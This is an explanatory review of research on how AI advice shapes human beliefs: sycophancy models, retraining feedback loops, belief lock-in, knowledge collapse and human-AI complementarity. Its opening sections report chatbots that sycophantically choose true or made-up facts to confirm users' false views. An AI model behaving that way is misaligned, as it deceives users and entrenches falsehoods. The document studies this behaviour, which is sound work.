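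In the model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round, the user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two relevant news items, each of which independently has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false view. With probability π, the chatbot responds sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the view the user just voiced, which may be something it made up. Otherwise, it responds impartially and reports one of the two items at random.

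Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when π was 1. Chatbots that made up claims at random also misled some users, but fewer than sycophantic ones did.

#### How true facts can mislead

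The danger remains even when the chatbot can report only true facts. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot can support this view unless both news items contradict it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore reports a fact supporting the false view 64% of the time, although only 40% of the facts support that view. If the user instead says that vaccines are safe, it reports such a fact only when both items support the false view, which happens 16% of the time.

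If p is the user's confidence in the false view, the chance that the next fact supports it is

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × [0.64 × p + 0.16 × (1 − p)]

A user who thinks the facts are a random sample multiplies the odds of a view by 1.5 each time a fact supports it. The user's belief tends to move towards the falsehood whenever the next fact has a more than even chance of supporting it. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, this happens once the user is more than 71% sure of the false view. If the the probability that a given reply is sycophantic, π, is 0.6, the tipping point rises to 85%. Below a π of about 0.42, there is no tipping point, and the facts favour the truth in the long run however wrong the user is.

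Chandra and colleagues found that truthful chatbots misled users significantly more often than impartial ones even when π was only 0.1. But they counted every user who reached 99% confidence in the false belief at any time, including those who would later have recovered. At that π, users would eventually abandon the false belief if the conversation continued. The belief can become entrenched only when π is above 0.42. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% for the sycophancy of leading models, though current models may differ.

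#### Users who expect flattery

The user in this model applies Bayes' rule correctly but is wrong about how the chatbot selects facts. After voicing the false view, someone who knew that the chatbot was truthful but always sycophantic would multiply the view's odds by only 0.84 ÷ 0.64 = 1.31 on hearing a supporting fact. They would divide the odds by 2.25 on hearing a contrary fact, because the chatbot would report one only if it had no supporting fact to report.

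Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and has to work out how often it is. This user was misled much less often than an unsuspecting one, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π, the rate of sycophancy, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was so frequent that the user noticed it and stopped relying on the chatbot. Sycophantic chatbots that stated only true facts misled this user more often than those that made things up, possibly because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

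A user who follows Bayes' rule, starts at even odds and has a correct model of the chatbot has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. So the large effects in the simulations come from users who mistake selected facts for a random sample. Small effects still matter for a product with a billion users, since 0.1% of them would be a million people.

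Real users may not respond to their suspicions as this ideal user does. In two widely reported cases, transcripts show that people came to suspect their chatbot of flattery but went on believing it. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others saw it as acceptable or even welcome.

#### A guessing game with a chatbot

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that makes up examples to fit the user's current hypothesis. They prove that if users take these examples for real evidence, the average belief across a large group of them never changes. For example, suppose 100 people each give a false hypothesis a 70% probability and the true one 30%. After long conversations, about 70 of them will be nearly certain of the false hypothesis and about 30 nearly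 certain of the true one. As a group, they are no closer to the truth than before, whereas examples from the real world would have led all 100 to it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They recruited 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people first think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their hypothesis and how sure they were of it. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Its instructions differed between groups:

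| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. The sequences that fitted a participant's hypothesis also obeyed the true rule, so the evidence was again genuine but selected. For example, seeing 8-10-12 doesn't help someone who suspects "increases by two" distinguish that guess from the true rule.

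Contradicting people's guesses helped less than showing them random examples, possibly because the contradicting examples were still chosen with the guess in mind. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but suggests "increases in equal steps", which is also wrong. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance.

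The large fall in confidence among participants given random sequences was mostly justified, since 70% of them never found the rule. However, 16% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The median session lasted under six minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the rule. Batista and Griffiths say that the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs because people hold them more firmly, or stronger because developers train models to avoid giving offence on those topics.

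### Retraining on decisions that the algorithm influenced

Developers also adapt an algorithm to its users when they retrain it on those users' decisions. Computer scientists use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may persuade drivers to take another road, so the jam never forms. Perdomo and colleagues set out the general theory in 2020.

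Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, apply the idea to cases in which the truth stays the same but the record of it changes. For example, a patient has the same illness whatever the algorithm predicts, but the prediction influences the doctor's diagnosis. The company that makes the algorithm then uses that diagnosis as the correct answer when it trains the next version, because finding out the true diagnosis for every patient would cost too much.

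Their model depends on one curve, the *collaborative characteristic function*. For each level of quality of the algorithm, it gives the quality of the decisions that people make with the algorithm's help. The company then trains the next version on these decisions. Sühr and colleagues assume that it learns them perfectly, so

quality of the next version = quality of people's decisions with the current version

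The next version of the algorithm is better than the current one if people improve on its advice, and worse if their decisions are worse than the advice. The process stops at a *stable point*, where people's decisions are exactly as good as the advice. Sühr and colleagues prove that quality never falls from one version to the next if people never make the advice worse, and never rises if people never improve on it. In both cases, the process eventually reaches a stable point.

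The algorithm's accuracy can settle at different levels depending on where it starts. As a made-up example, suppose each new version matches the accuracy of the doctors who used the previous one. If the algorithm is right more than 75% of the time, doctors catch some of its errors, and their accuracy ends up 40% of the way from the algorithm's accuracy to 90%. A worse algorithm confuses them, and their accuracy ends up 40% of the way from the algorithm's to 60%. If the first version is right 80% of the time, later versions rise to 84%, then 86.4%, and gradually approach 90%. If the first version is right 70% of the time, later versions fall to 66%, then 63.6%, and gradually approach 60%.

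The company can't tell from its own data which of these two histories occurred, because it judges each version by how well it reproduces the doctors' latest diagnoses, and every version reproduces them perfectly.

If a lender trains its algorithm on the decisions of an officer who refuses all seasonal workers, the algorithm learns to recommend refusing them. The officer agrees, and next year's version learns the same thing, so the system is already at a stable point. This can continue even if the officer and the algorithm are right about every other applicant.

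#### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues estimated the curve for a task where the truth is known, the knapsack problem, in which people choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The 1,408 participants each solved ten problems, with suggestions from algorithms of varying quality.

People improved on suggestions of many levels of quality. But they sometimes handed in a solution worse than the one suggested, although they could easily have compared the total values and kept the better one. Paying people for better solutions made no detectable difference. Sühr and colleagues calculate from the estimated curve that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the highest possible value.

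This result is encouraging, but the 92% comes from combining different people's responses to different algorithms, not from following one system through many rounds of retraining. Advice is also unusually easy to check in the knapsack task, because people can add up the values of the suggested items and compare the total with their own. A doctor can't compare a suggested diagnosis with their own in this way.

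It is also optimistic to assume that the algorithm learns perfectly. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on noisy human judgments, it exaggerated the bias in them. Retraining a real algorithm on its users' judgments could therefore increase its bias even when users pass on its advice unchanged.

### Many users and one model

When many people use the same AI model, one person's mistake can reach everyone else. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could make a whole population permanently confident in something false, even if nobody starts out biased.

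Suppose a loan officer sees a default rate of 14% in a small sample of files and enters it into an AI model that learns from its users. When the officer later asks the model for the default rate, it returns 14%. If the officer takes this for independent confirmation, they count their own files twice, an error called correlation neglect. The officer then reports the figure to the model with more confidence, which raises the model's confidence in turn, and the error repeats in every round.

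In Qiu and colleagues' model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new measurement that is right on average but has some random error. Users talk only to the AI. Each belief consists of a best estimate and a *precision*, which measures confidence and is the inverse of the variance. Users multiply the AI's precision by λ₂, their trust in the AI, and add the result to the precision of their own measurements. The AI does the same with each user's precision, using λ₁, its trust in users. Estimates are averages weighted by precision.

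Trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. The result depends on a single number:

g = number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

The number g is the factor by which the total weight of a piece of evidence changes on each trip from a user to the AI and back to all the users. If there are 100 users and both kinds of trust are 0.09, g is 0.81. One user's measurement then returns with 81% of its original weight after the first trip, 66% after the second, and so on, spread over all the users each time. The original weight and all the returns add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times the original weight. Every measurement's weight eventually grows by the same factor, so the average still approaches the truth as more measurements come in.

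If both kinds of trust are 0.11, g is 1.21, and each echo of a measurement has 1.21 times the weight of the one before. After 50 round trips, the latest echo of an early measurement has about 13,800 times the weight of the original. Each new measurement starts with its ordinary weight and never catches up, so the measurements from the first ten round trips keep about 85% of the total weight forever. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users' combined beliefs are certain to converge to the exact truth if g is 1 or less, but have zero probability of doing so if g is above 1.

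#### How wrong the group would be

Under the theorem, the group can't get the answer exactly right, but it may still come close. In the example with 100 users, if only users make measurements, the final belief is about as accurate as an average of 2,100 independent measurements. If a single measurement is typically off by 10, the group will typically be off by only 0.2, though it will be far too confident in its answer.

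The error is larger with fewer users. With a single user and the same g, the final belief is based on the equivalent of about 21 measurements and would typically be off by 2.2. The error is also larger if the early measurements share a bias, because averaging over many users doesn't remove errors they have in common. A hundred loan officers who learned the job from the same handbook could all start out wrong about seasonal workers in the same direction.

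The threshold may also be harder to reach than the formula implies. In the formula, any level of trust is enough if there are enough users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to lower their trust as a group gets larger, which would keep g down.

#### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert that summarised all the opinions. In each round, the simulated users read the summary and revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from near the middle to about 0.9.

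These simulated users had instructions to consult the expert and trust it to a set degree, and they received no new evidence from anywhere else. The questions were mostly about values and had no agreed answer, so the simulation shows how agreement can arise but not how false beliefs do. It also may not reflect how people behave.

To look for the loop in real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They counted two concepts as more different if the smallest branch containing both was larger. They then measured the average difference between concepts in users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

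This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In both groups, the trend bent downwards at all three switches to a newer version of the model that had enough data. An analysis of the most active users, which took account of who they were, found changes in the same direction on all six measures of diversity. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

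The evidence for a feedback loop is weak. The researchers describe it as early-stage and say they don't know why diversity fell. A new version might also change what people ask because it writes differently or refuses different requests, even if it has learned nothing from its users. People who mention a narrower range of concepts don't necessarily hold narrower beliefs or false ones.

### When good advice wears away shared knowledge

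Many users can lose knowledge even if nobody double-counts evidence. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who need both general and personal knowledge to make a good decision. An investor, for example, has to understand how stocks and bonds work and how much risk they can afford. General knowledge makes personal knowledge more useful, and people usually acquire both through the same effort. Someone who studies their own finances also learns something about markets and passes a little of it on to the community.

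When an AI gives good personal advice, people have less reason to put effort into learning for themselves. Cutting back is sensible for each person, since the advice replaces most of what they would have learned about their own situation. But they also contribute less to general knowledge, and they have no incentive to consider that loss because it falls almost entirely on others.

A simplified example shows how this can lead to collapse. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, from 0 to 1, and a the accuracy of the AI's personal advice, also from 0 to 1. Suppose that studying costs a person 0.3 in effort and brings them a benefit of

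K × (1 − a)

General knowledge, K, rises towards 1 if people study and falls towards 0 if they don't, because old knowledge goes out of date. Without AI advice, people study as long as K is above 0.3. With advice of accuracy 0.5, they study only if K is above 0.6, so a community at 0.5 that would have recovered by itself now loses its knowledge. Once accuracy exceeds 0.7, studying isn't worth the effort even at the highest possible K, so general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level.

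Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model if people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives. The model can then have two lasting states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate advice makes a collapse to no general knowledge possible from more starting points and, beyond a threshold, inevitable. People's long-run welfare is generally highest at an intermediate level of accuracy, so they consider deliberately making the AI's advice less accurate to keep people learning. Better sharing of the general knowledge that people produce always helps, because it makes their own effort more rewarding.

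Studies of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, offer some evidence that contributions to shared knowledge may already be falling. Activity on Stack Overflow has declined as people turned to AI for answers, and people are reading and writing less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These studies measure activity on two websites rather than what people know, and others may already have answered some of the questions that people stopped posting.

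Knowledge collapse also differs from an entrenched misbelief. The people in this model know how good their information is, so they end up ignorant but not mistaken. Such a community might still find it harder to correct misbeliefs that arise in other ways, since fewer members would be looking at their own evidence.

### What fresh data would change

Only one of these processes requires errors in what the algorithm outputs or learns. The others can happen with true facts, accurate averages or excellent advice, and data from outside the feedback loop affects them differently.

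| Process | Is an inaccurate algorithm necessary? | Effect of fresh outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised examples | No, leaving out true examples is enough | Shows learners the categories they missed |
| Agreeable chatbot | No, selecting true facts is enough | Corrects the user if there is enough of it |
| Retraining on decisions | Yes, errors have to enter the training data | Reveals the errors and can replace them |
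| Mutual trust between users and AI | No, repeated counting is enough | Prevails only if trust is below the threshold |
| Knowledge collapse | No, accurate advice causes it | Preserves some general knowledge |

The more sycophantic a chatbot is, the more outside facts its user needs to correct a false belief. Take a user of Chandra and colleagues' truthful chatbot who is almost certain of the false view and treats all facts alike. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, 64% of its facts support the falsehood and 36% the truth, a margin of 28 points. Facts from an impartial source favour the truth by 60% to 40%, a margin of 20 points, so the user would need more than 1.4 outside facts for every fact from the chatbot. If the chatbot is sycophantic 60% of the time (π = 0.6), fewer than one outside fact for every two from the chatbot would be enough.

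If a company that retrains its algorithm on users' decisions had independent experts establish the true diagnosis for just 100 randomly chosen patients, it could easily tell whether the algorithm was right 90% of the time or 60%. To improve the algorithm, the company would also have to train it on verified cases. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients, and at least limiting the training data to decisions that are probably correct.

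Fresh data help much less against repeated counting. Users in Qiu and colleagues' model already make new measurements in every round, but above the threshold these don't correct the belief. In the example where g is 1.21, a study that could have settled the question at the start would have to be thousands of times larger to have the same effect after 50 round trips. Lowering trust would work better. If that reduced g to 0.81 at that point, the repeatedly counted evidence would shrink back to its original weight in about 45 round trips, and new measurements would then outweigh it. Users could also avoid the problem by tracking where the AI's evidence came from, so that they didn't count their own twice.

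In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, outside data can come from AI systems that generate knowledge without human effort. As long as such data can't fully replace what people learn, the collapse still happens but leaves some general knowledge in place. In the simplified example with advice of accuracy 0.5, a single large contribution that raised K above 0.6 would get people studying again. With advice of accuracy 0.8, they would have no reason to start, and the new knowledge would gradually go out of date like the old.

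## Do wrong beliefs stop a person and an algorithm from doing better together than either alone?

A lender could tolerate some wrong beliefs among its loan officers if the officers and the algorithm still made better decisions together than either would alone. This complementarity is possible because each may have information the other lacks, and because they may make different mistakes.

Amin and colleagues illustrate the value of separate information with a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor relies on a bedside examination and the algorithm on laboratory records. Each flags 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from either, taken by itself, means a 6.5% chance of illness, but flags from both mean an 83% chance. If a treatment is too risky to give when the chance of illness is below 50%, only flags from both would justify it.

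*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows that, at any given levels of accuracy, the more a person's and an algorithm's errors overlap, the less they can gain by working together. Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about only four or so patients, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would get about 96 right. If they are wrong about the same 20 patients, choosing between them can't get more than 80 right.

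Both examples show what is possible. To get 96 patients right, the doctor has to know when to believe the algorithm, but a doctor who gets selective feedback may never even learn whether the algorithm is better than they are overall.

### How often the gains have appeared

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a fairly large effect, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

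The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
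| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. On this view, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments didn't measure what participants believed about their own skill.

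Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies and extract the results. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they report on 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all new to the analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20, but the effect is still clearly negative. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably provides little evidence about the newest models.

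*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, treatment failed for about 2% of patients whether or not their clinician had help from a language model. That trial didn't test the model alone, so it can't show whether the model would have done better without the clinicians.

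#### Conversation compared with one-way advice

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, conversation raised people's accuracy by 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

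People improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. People gained more from working with the model if their messages showed more attention to what it knew and didn't know, though they were no better than others at answering the questions alone. This suggests that forming accurate beliefs about an algorithm is a separate skill from answering the questions.

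Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply. People did worse with advice than without it on every question the AI got wrong. They did better with advice when the AI was right, but achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible for someone who always knew when to follow the AI.

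The two datasets differ in tasks and participants as well as in the form of the advice, so conversation may not explain the whole contrast. Current models would answer far more of these questions correctly on their own, so a person would have less to add.

### What advice adds and what misuse takes away

Amin and colleagues split the benefit of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the algorithm's extra information − penalty for misusing it

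In symbols, this is

L(user alone) − L(user with advice) = v(A | H) − E[L(δ\*, δ̂)]

L is the loss, such as the squared error of a forecast. H is what the user knows, and A is the advice. v(A | H) is how much the expected loss would fall if the user combined the advice perfectly with what they know. δ\* is the best possible decision given H and A, and δ̂ is the decision the user actually makes. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared gap between these two decisions. The identity also holds for some other common measures of loss. It assumes that the user makes the best use of H when deciding alone.

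The value term depends on what the user already knows. An algorithm can do very well on a benchmark and have almost no value to an expert who has seen the same evidence. Wrong beliefs affect the penalty term, which is zero for a perfectly rational user with correct beliefs, so advice can't hurt that user. For anyone else, advice does harm if the penalty is larger than the value.

For complementarity, the pair also has to beat the algorithm. The same reasoning, applied from the algorithm's side, gives

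L(algorithm alone) − L(user with advice) = v(H | A) − E[L(δ\*, δ̂)]

where v(H | A) is the value of what the user knows beyond what the algorithm knows. The pair therefore does better than either alone only if the penalty is smaller than both values.

#### Counting the same scan twice

Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of counting shared evidence twice. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a tumour, and the doctor and an algorithm are each right 80% of the time about whether a patient has one. Both work from the same scan and are misled by the same shadows, so they always agree.

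The doctor sees what looks like a tumour, which puts the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. The algorithm reports a tumour too. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation, they multiply the odds by four again and get 16 to 1, or 94%. The correct probability is still 80%, because the algorithm's reading added no new information. If surgery makes sense only above 90%, the doctor will now operate on patients they would otherwise have sent for another test, and a fifth of those patients will have no tumour.

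We can apply the identity to this example, measuring loss as the squared error of the doctor's stated probability. The doctor's expected loss alone is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The value of the advice is zero. The penalty is (0.94 − 0.80)², or about 0.02, so the loss with advice is 0.18.

If the algorithm had used a blood test whose errors were unrelated to the doctor's, the same arithmetic would have been correct. The doctor and the algorithm would agree on 68% of patients and be right about 94% of those. For the other 32%, the doctor would correctly put the probability at 50%. The expected loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. Whether the doctor's calculation helps or harms therefore depends only on where the algorithm's evidence comes from.

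There is evidence that experts make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two.

#### How much overlap is too much

Real users and algorithms usually share some evidence but not all. In Amin and colleagues' model, overlap is the share of the algorithm's evidence that the user already has. Suppose it is two thirds, and the user treats all of the evidence as new. With no evidence, the expected squared error would be 1, and the user's own evidence reduces it to 0.5. The formulas in the paper then give these results for algorithms with different amounts of evidence:

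| Algorithm's evidence, relative to the user's | Value to the user | Value of the user's evidence to the algorithm | Penalty | Who does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.017 | 0.184 | 0.024 | User alone |
| The same | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.027 | Both together |
| A quarter more | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.033 | Algorithm alone |

With this much overlap, the pair does best only if the algorithm has between 0.67 and 1.11 times as much evidence as the user. If the overlap is below half, advice always helps the user, however weak the algorithm is. If it is above three quarters, the pair is never the best choice. (That upper limit depends on how much the user knows to begin with.)

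Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm draws more evidence from the same pool. If so, an improving algorithm will eventually do better alone than with a user, unless users learn to allow for the overlap. This can happen even when both are good at the task. The user in this model knows exactly how accurate each is, and is wrong only about how their errors are related. The model's main weakness is that overlap is hard to measure, and the paper doesn't measure it in any real setting.

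### When the user doesn't know how good the algorithm is

Most users don't know how accurate an algorithm is on their own cases. Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a user can still be sure of benefiting from the algorithm in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. The user can request as many predictions as they like and compare them with their own, but can't easily find out how closely the algorithm's predictions match the truth.

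A gain is guaranteed if two conditions hold:

- The algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the truth to at least some minimum degree.
- The errors of user and algorithm are unrelated or negatively correlated, so that when one is too high the other tends not to be.

The user first works out what the algorithm would usually predict, given their own forecast. They then raise their forecast a little if the algorithm's actual prediction is higher than that, and lower their forecast a little if it is lower. When the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, the algorithm's forecast tends to be too low if the user's is too high, so a small adjustment in its direction brings the user closer to the truth on average. The user only needs to know that the algorithm is at least as good as the minimum, not how good it is.

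If the errors are positively correlated, the algorithm's prediction may just repeat the user's own mistake. A guaranteed gain then exists only if

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest covariance the errors might have, δ is the smallest covariance the algorithm's predictions might have with the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the user's forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in the user's forecasts is error, γ has to be below 0.2. More skilled users have less room for shared errors. If only 10% of the variation is error, γ has to be below 0.04.

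#### Are the errors of people and language models related?

Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's for future events in ForecastBench and for the results of 43 social science experiments in TESS. GPT-5's errors were positively correlated with people's in both sets, at 0.963 for ForecastBench and 0.216 for TESS.

They also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors different, such as asking it to correct for likely human mistakes or to argue against the obvious view. The correlation became negative only once, when contrarian reasoning on the TESS questions brought it to −0.338. Combining the two sets of forecasts then reduced the squared error by 6.5% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. The model's own forecasts were less accurate with this prompt, but they were more useful in combination because their errors differed from the human ones.

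The figure of 0.963 may not be typical. The human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would get 0.25. Forecasts that bad suggest something unusual about the data. The TESS result is more plausible but is based on far fewer questions. Newer models may also make different errors from GPT-5's.

### Giving advice the same weight every time

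A user may know something the algorithm doesn't in some cases but not in others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to ignore this difference and average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time.

Suppose a shop manager and an algorithm forecast weekly sales. In an ordinary week, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 and the manager guesses 120. In a festival week, which is missing from the algorithm's data, the algorithm predicts 100 and the manager correctly predicts 140. A manager who always averages the two forecasts is off by 10 in ordinary weeks and by 20 in festival weeks. If both kinds of week are equally common, a fixed weight of 80% on the manager's forecast gives the smallest average squared error, but the result is still off by 16 in ordinary weeks and by 8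 in festival weeks. A manager who used the algorithm's forecast in ordinary weeks and their own in festival weeks would make no errors.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They gave the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, so they followed it too closely when they had valuable information of their own and not closely enough when they didn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%. In a third, steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for what they alone knew reduced the error by 34%.

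People may weight the algorithm's advice constantly because of a wrong belief, for example that it already accounts for the festival, or out of a habit they would drop if they thought about it. Showing people the features helped, which suggests that beliefs about what the algorithm takes into account are at least part of the cause.

People's judgments contain useful information even when people can't combine them well with the algorithm's. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), a statistical formula combined human and machine judgments based on how confident each person or machine was. Adding a person improved teams of machines even in a condition where most of the machines were better than people. Berger and colleagues also note that combining independent judgments statistically has well-documented benefits. So the losses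 in the meta-analyses don't show that people had nothing to add.

### What repeated use changes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one round or one short session. In the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis, the typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session without learning any outcomes. Amin and colleagues leave repeated interaction to future work. Claims about what happens over months or years are therefore inferred from their mathematical identity and from separate experiments on learning, none of which tested long-term use directly.

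If users learned from experience how much their evidence overlaps with the algorithm's, the penalty would shrink. In the example with two-thirds overlap and equal evidence, the benefit of advice would rise from 0.019 to 0.045 per case. The penalty persists when the wrong belief is entrenched. The doctor who counts the same scan twice loses 0.02 per patient, and will keep losing it if they never learn the true diagnoses. The algorithm's advice also matches their own diagnosis every time, which may well increase their confidence in both.

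This doctor would learn from outcomes that a fifth of their near-certain diagnoses are wrong, but they might still draw the wrong conclusion. If they are sure of their own skill and sure that the readings are independent, they could decide that the algorithm is no better than a coin toss, provided they overlook the fact that it always agrees with them. Their estimate would return to the correct 80%. But if a later version of the algorithm also used blood tests, they would ignore the useful information it added.

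An algorithm that adapts to a user's wrong belief can avoid the penalty by giving up some value. In Noti and colleagues' three-test example, hiding the most informative test avoids a penalty of 0.25, but the pair loses the test's value of 0.09 for every later patient. A hospital that looked only for misused advice would miss this loss.

#### Better users with less to add

Learning from an algorithm can also make a user more accurate while reducing what they contribute. In a made-up example with 100 patients, a doctor's errors are at first unrelated to the algorithm's. After a year of advice, the doctor has learned most of what the algorithm gets right, along with most of its mistakes.

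| Number of patients out of 100 | Before | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, deciding alone | 70 | 78 |
| Algorithm right | 80 | 80 |
| Doctor right where the algorithm is wrong | 14 | 2 |
| At least one of them right | 94 | 82 |
| Doctor and algorithm agree | 62 | 94 |
| Right when they agree | 56 (90%) | 76 (81%) |

The doctor now gets eight more patients right, so judged by a test of unaided skill, the year would look like a success. But the most patients the doctor and the algorithm could get right together has fallen from 94 to 82. Their agreement has also become more common and less informative. A doctor who knew their new accuracy but still treated the two readings as independent would be 93% sure whenever the readings agreed, when they should be only 81% sure.

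Separate experiments support parts of this account. In the 2025 experiment by Vicente, Matute and colleagues, medical students who had used a biased AI later made more errors on the kind of sample it had got wrong and slightly fewer on the others. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw the algorithm's score in every case made first predictions closer to that score. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that average accuracy can hide such a change, and recommends measuring people's accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

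The algorithm's errors can also come to match the person's. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then consulted an assistant. The more of a person's mistakes the assistant repeated in its advice, the worse their final ranking was.

Convergence need not make today's decisions worse. The doctor could have got 94 right only by always knowing which answer to trust, and may have got far fewer. If they were guessing which to trust whenever they disagreed with the algorithm, they would have got 75 right before convergence and 79 after. But convergence reduces what better collaboration could have achieved, and the chance that someone notices when the algorithm goes wrong.

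Experience might also improve collaboration. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, studies that gave participants outcome feedback tended to show a small gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (0.12), while those without it tended to show a loss (−0.17). The difference was larger where the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). These comparisons are between studies, none of which varied feedback at random. In three studies with data on individual trials, people came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time if they had informative signals to learn from, which makes their decisions better but also more like the AI's.

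### When the algorithm should decide alone

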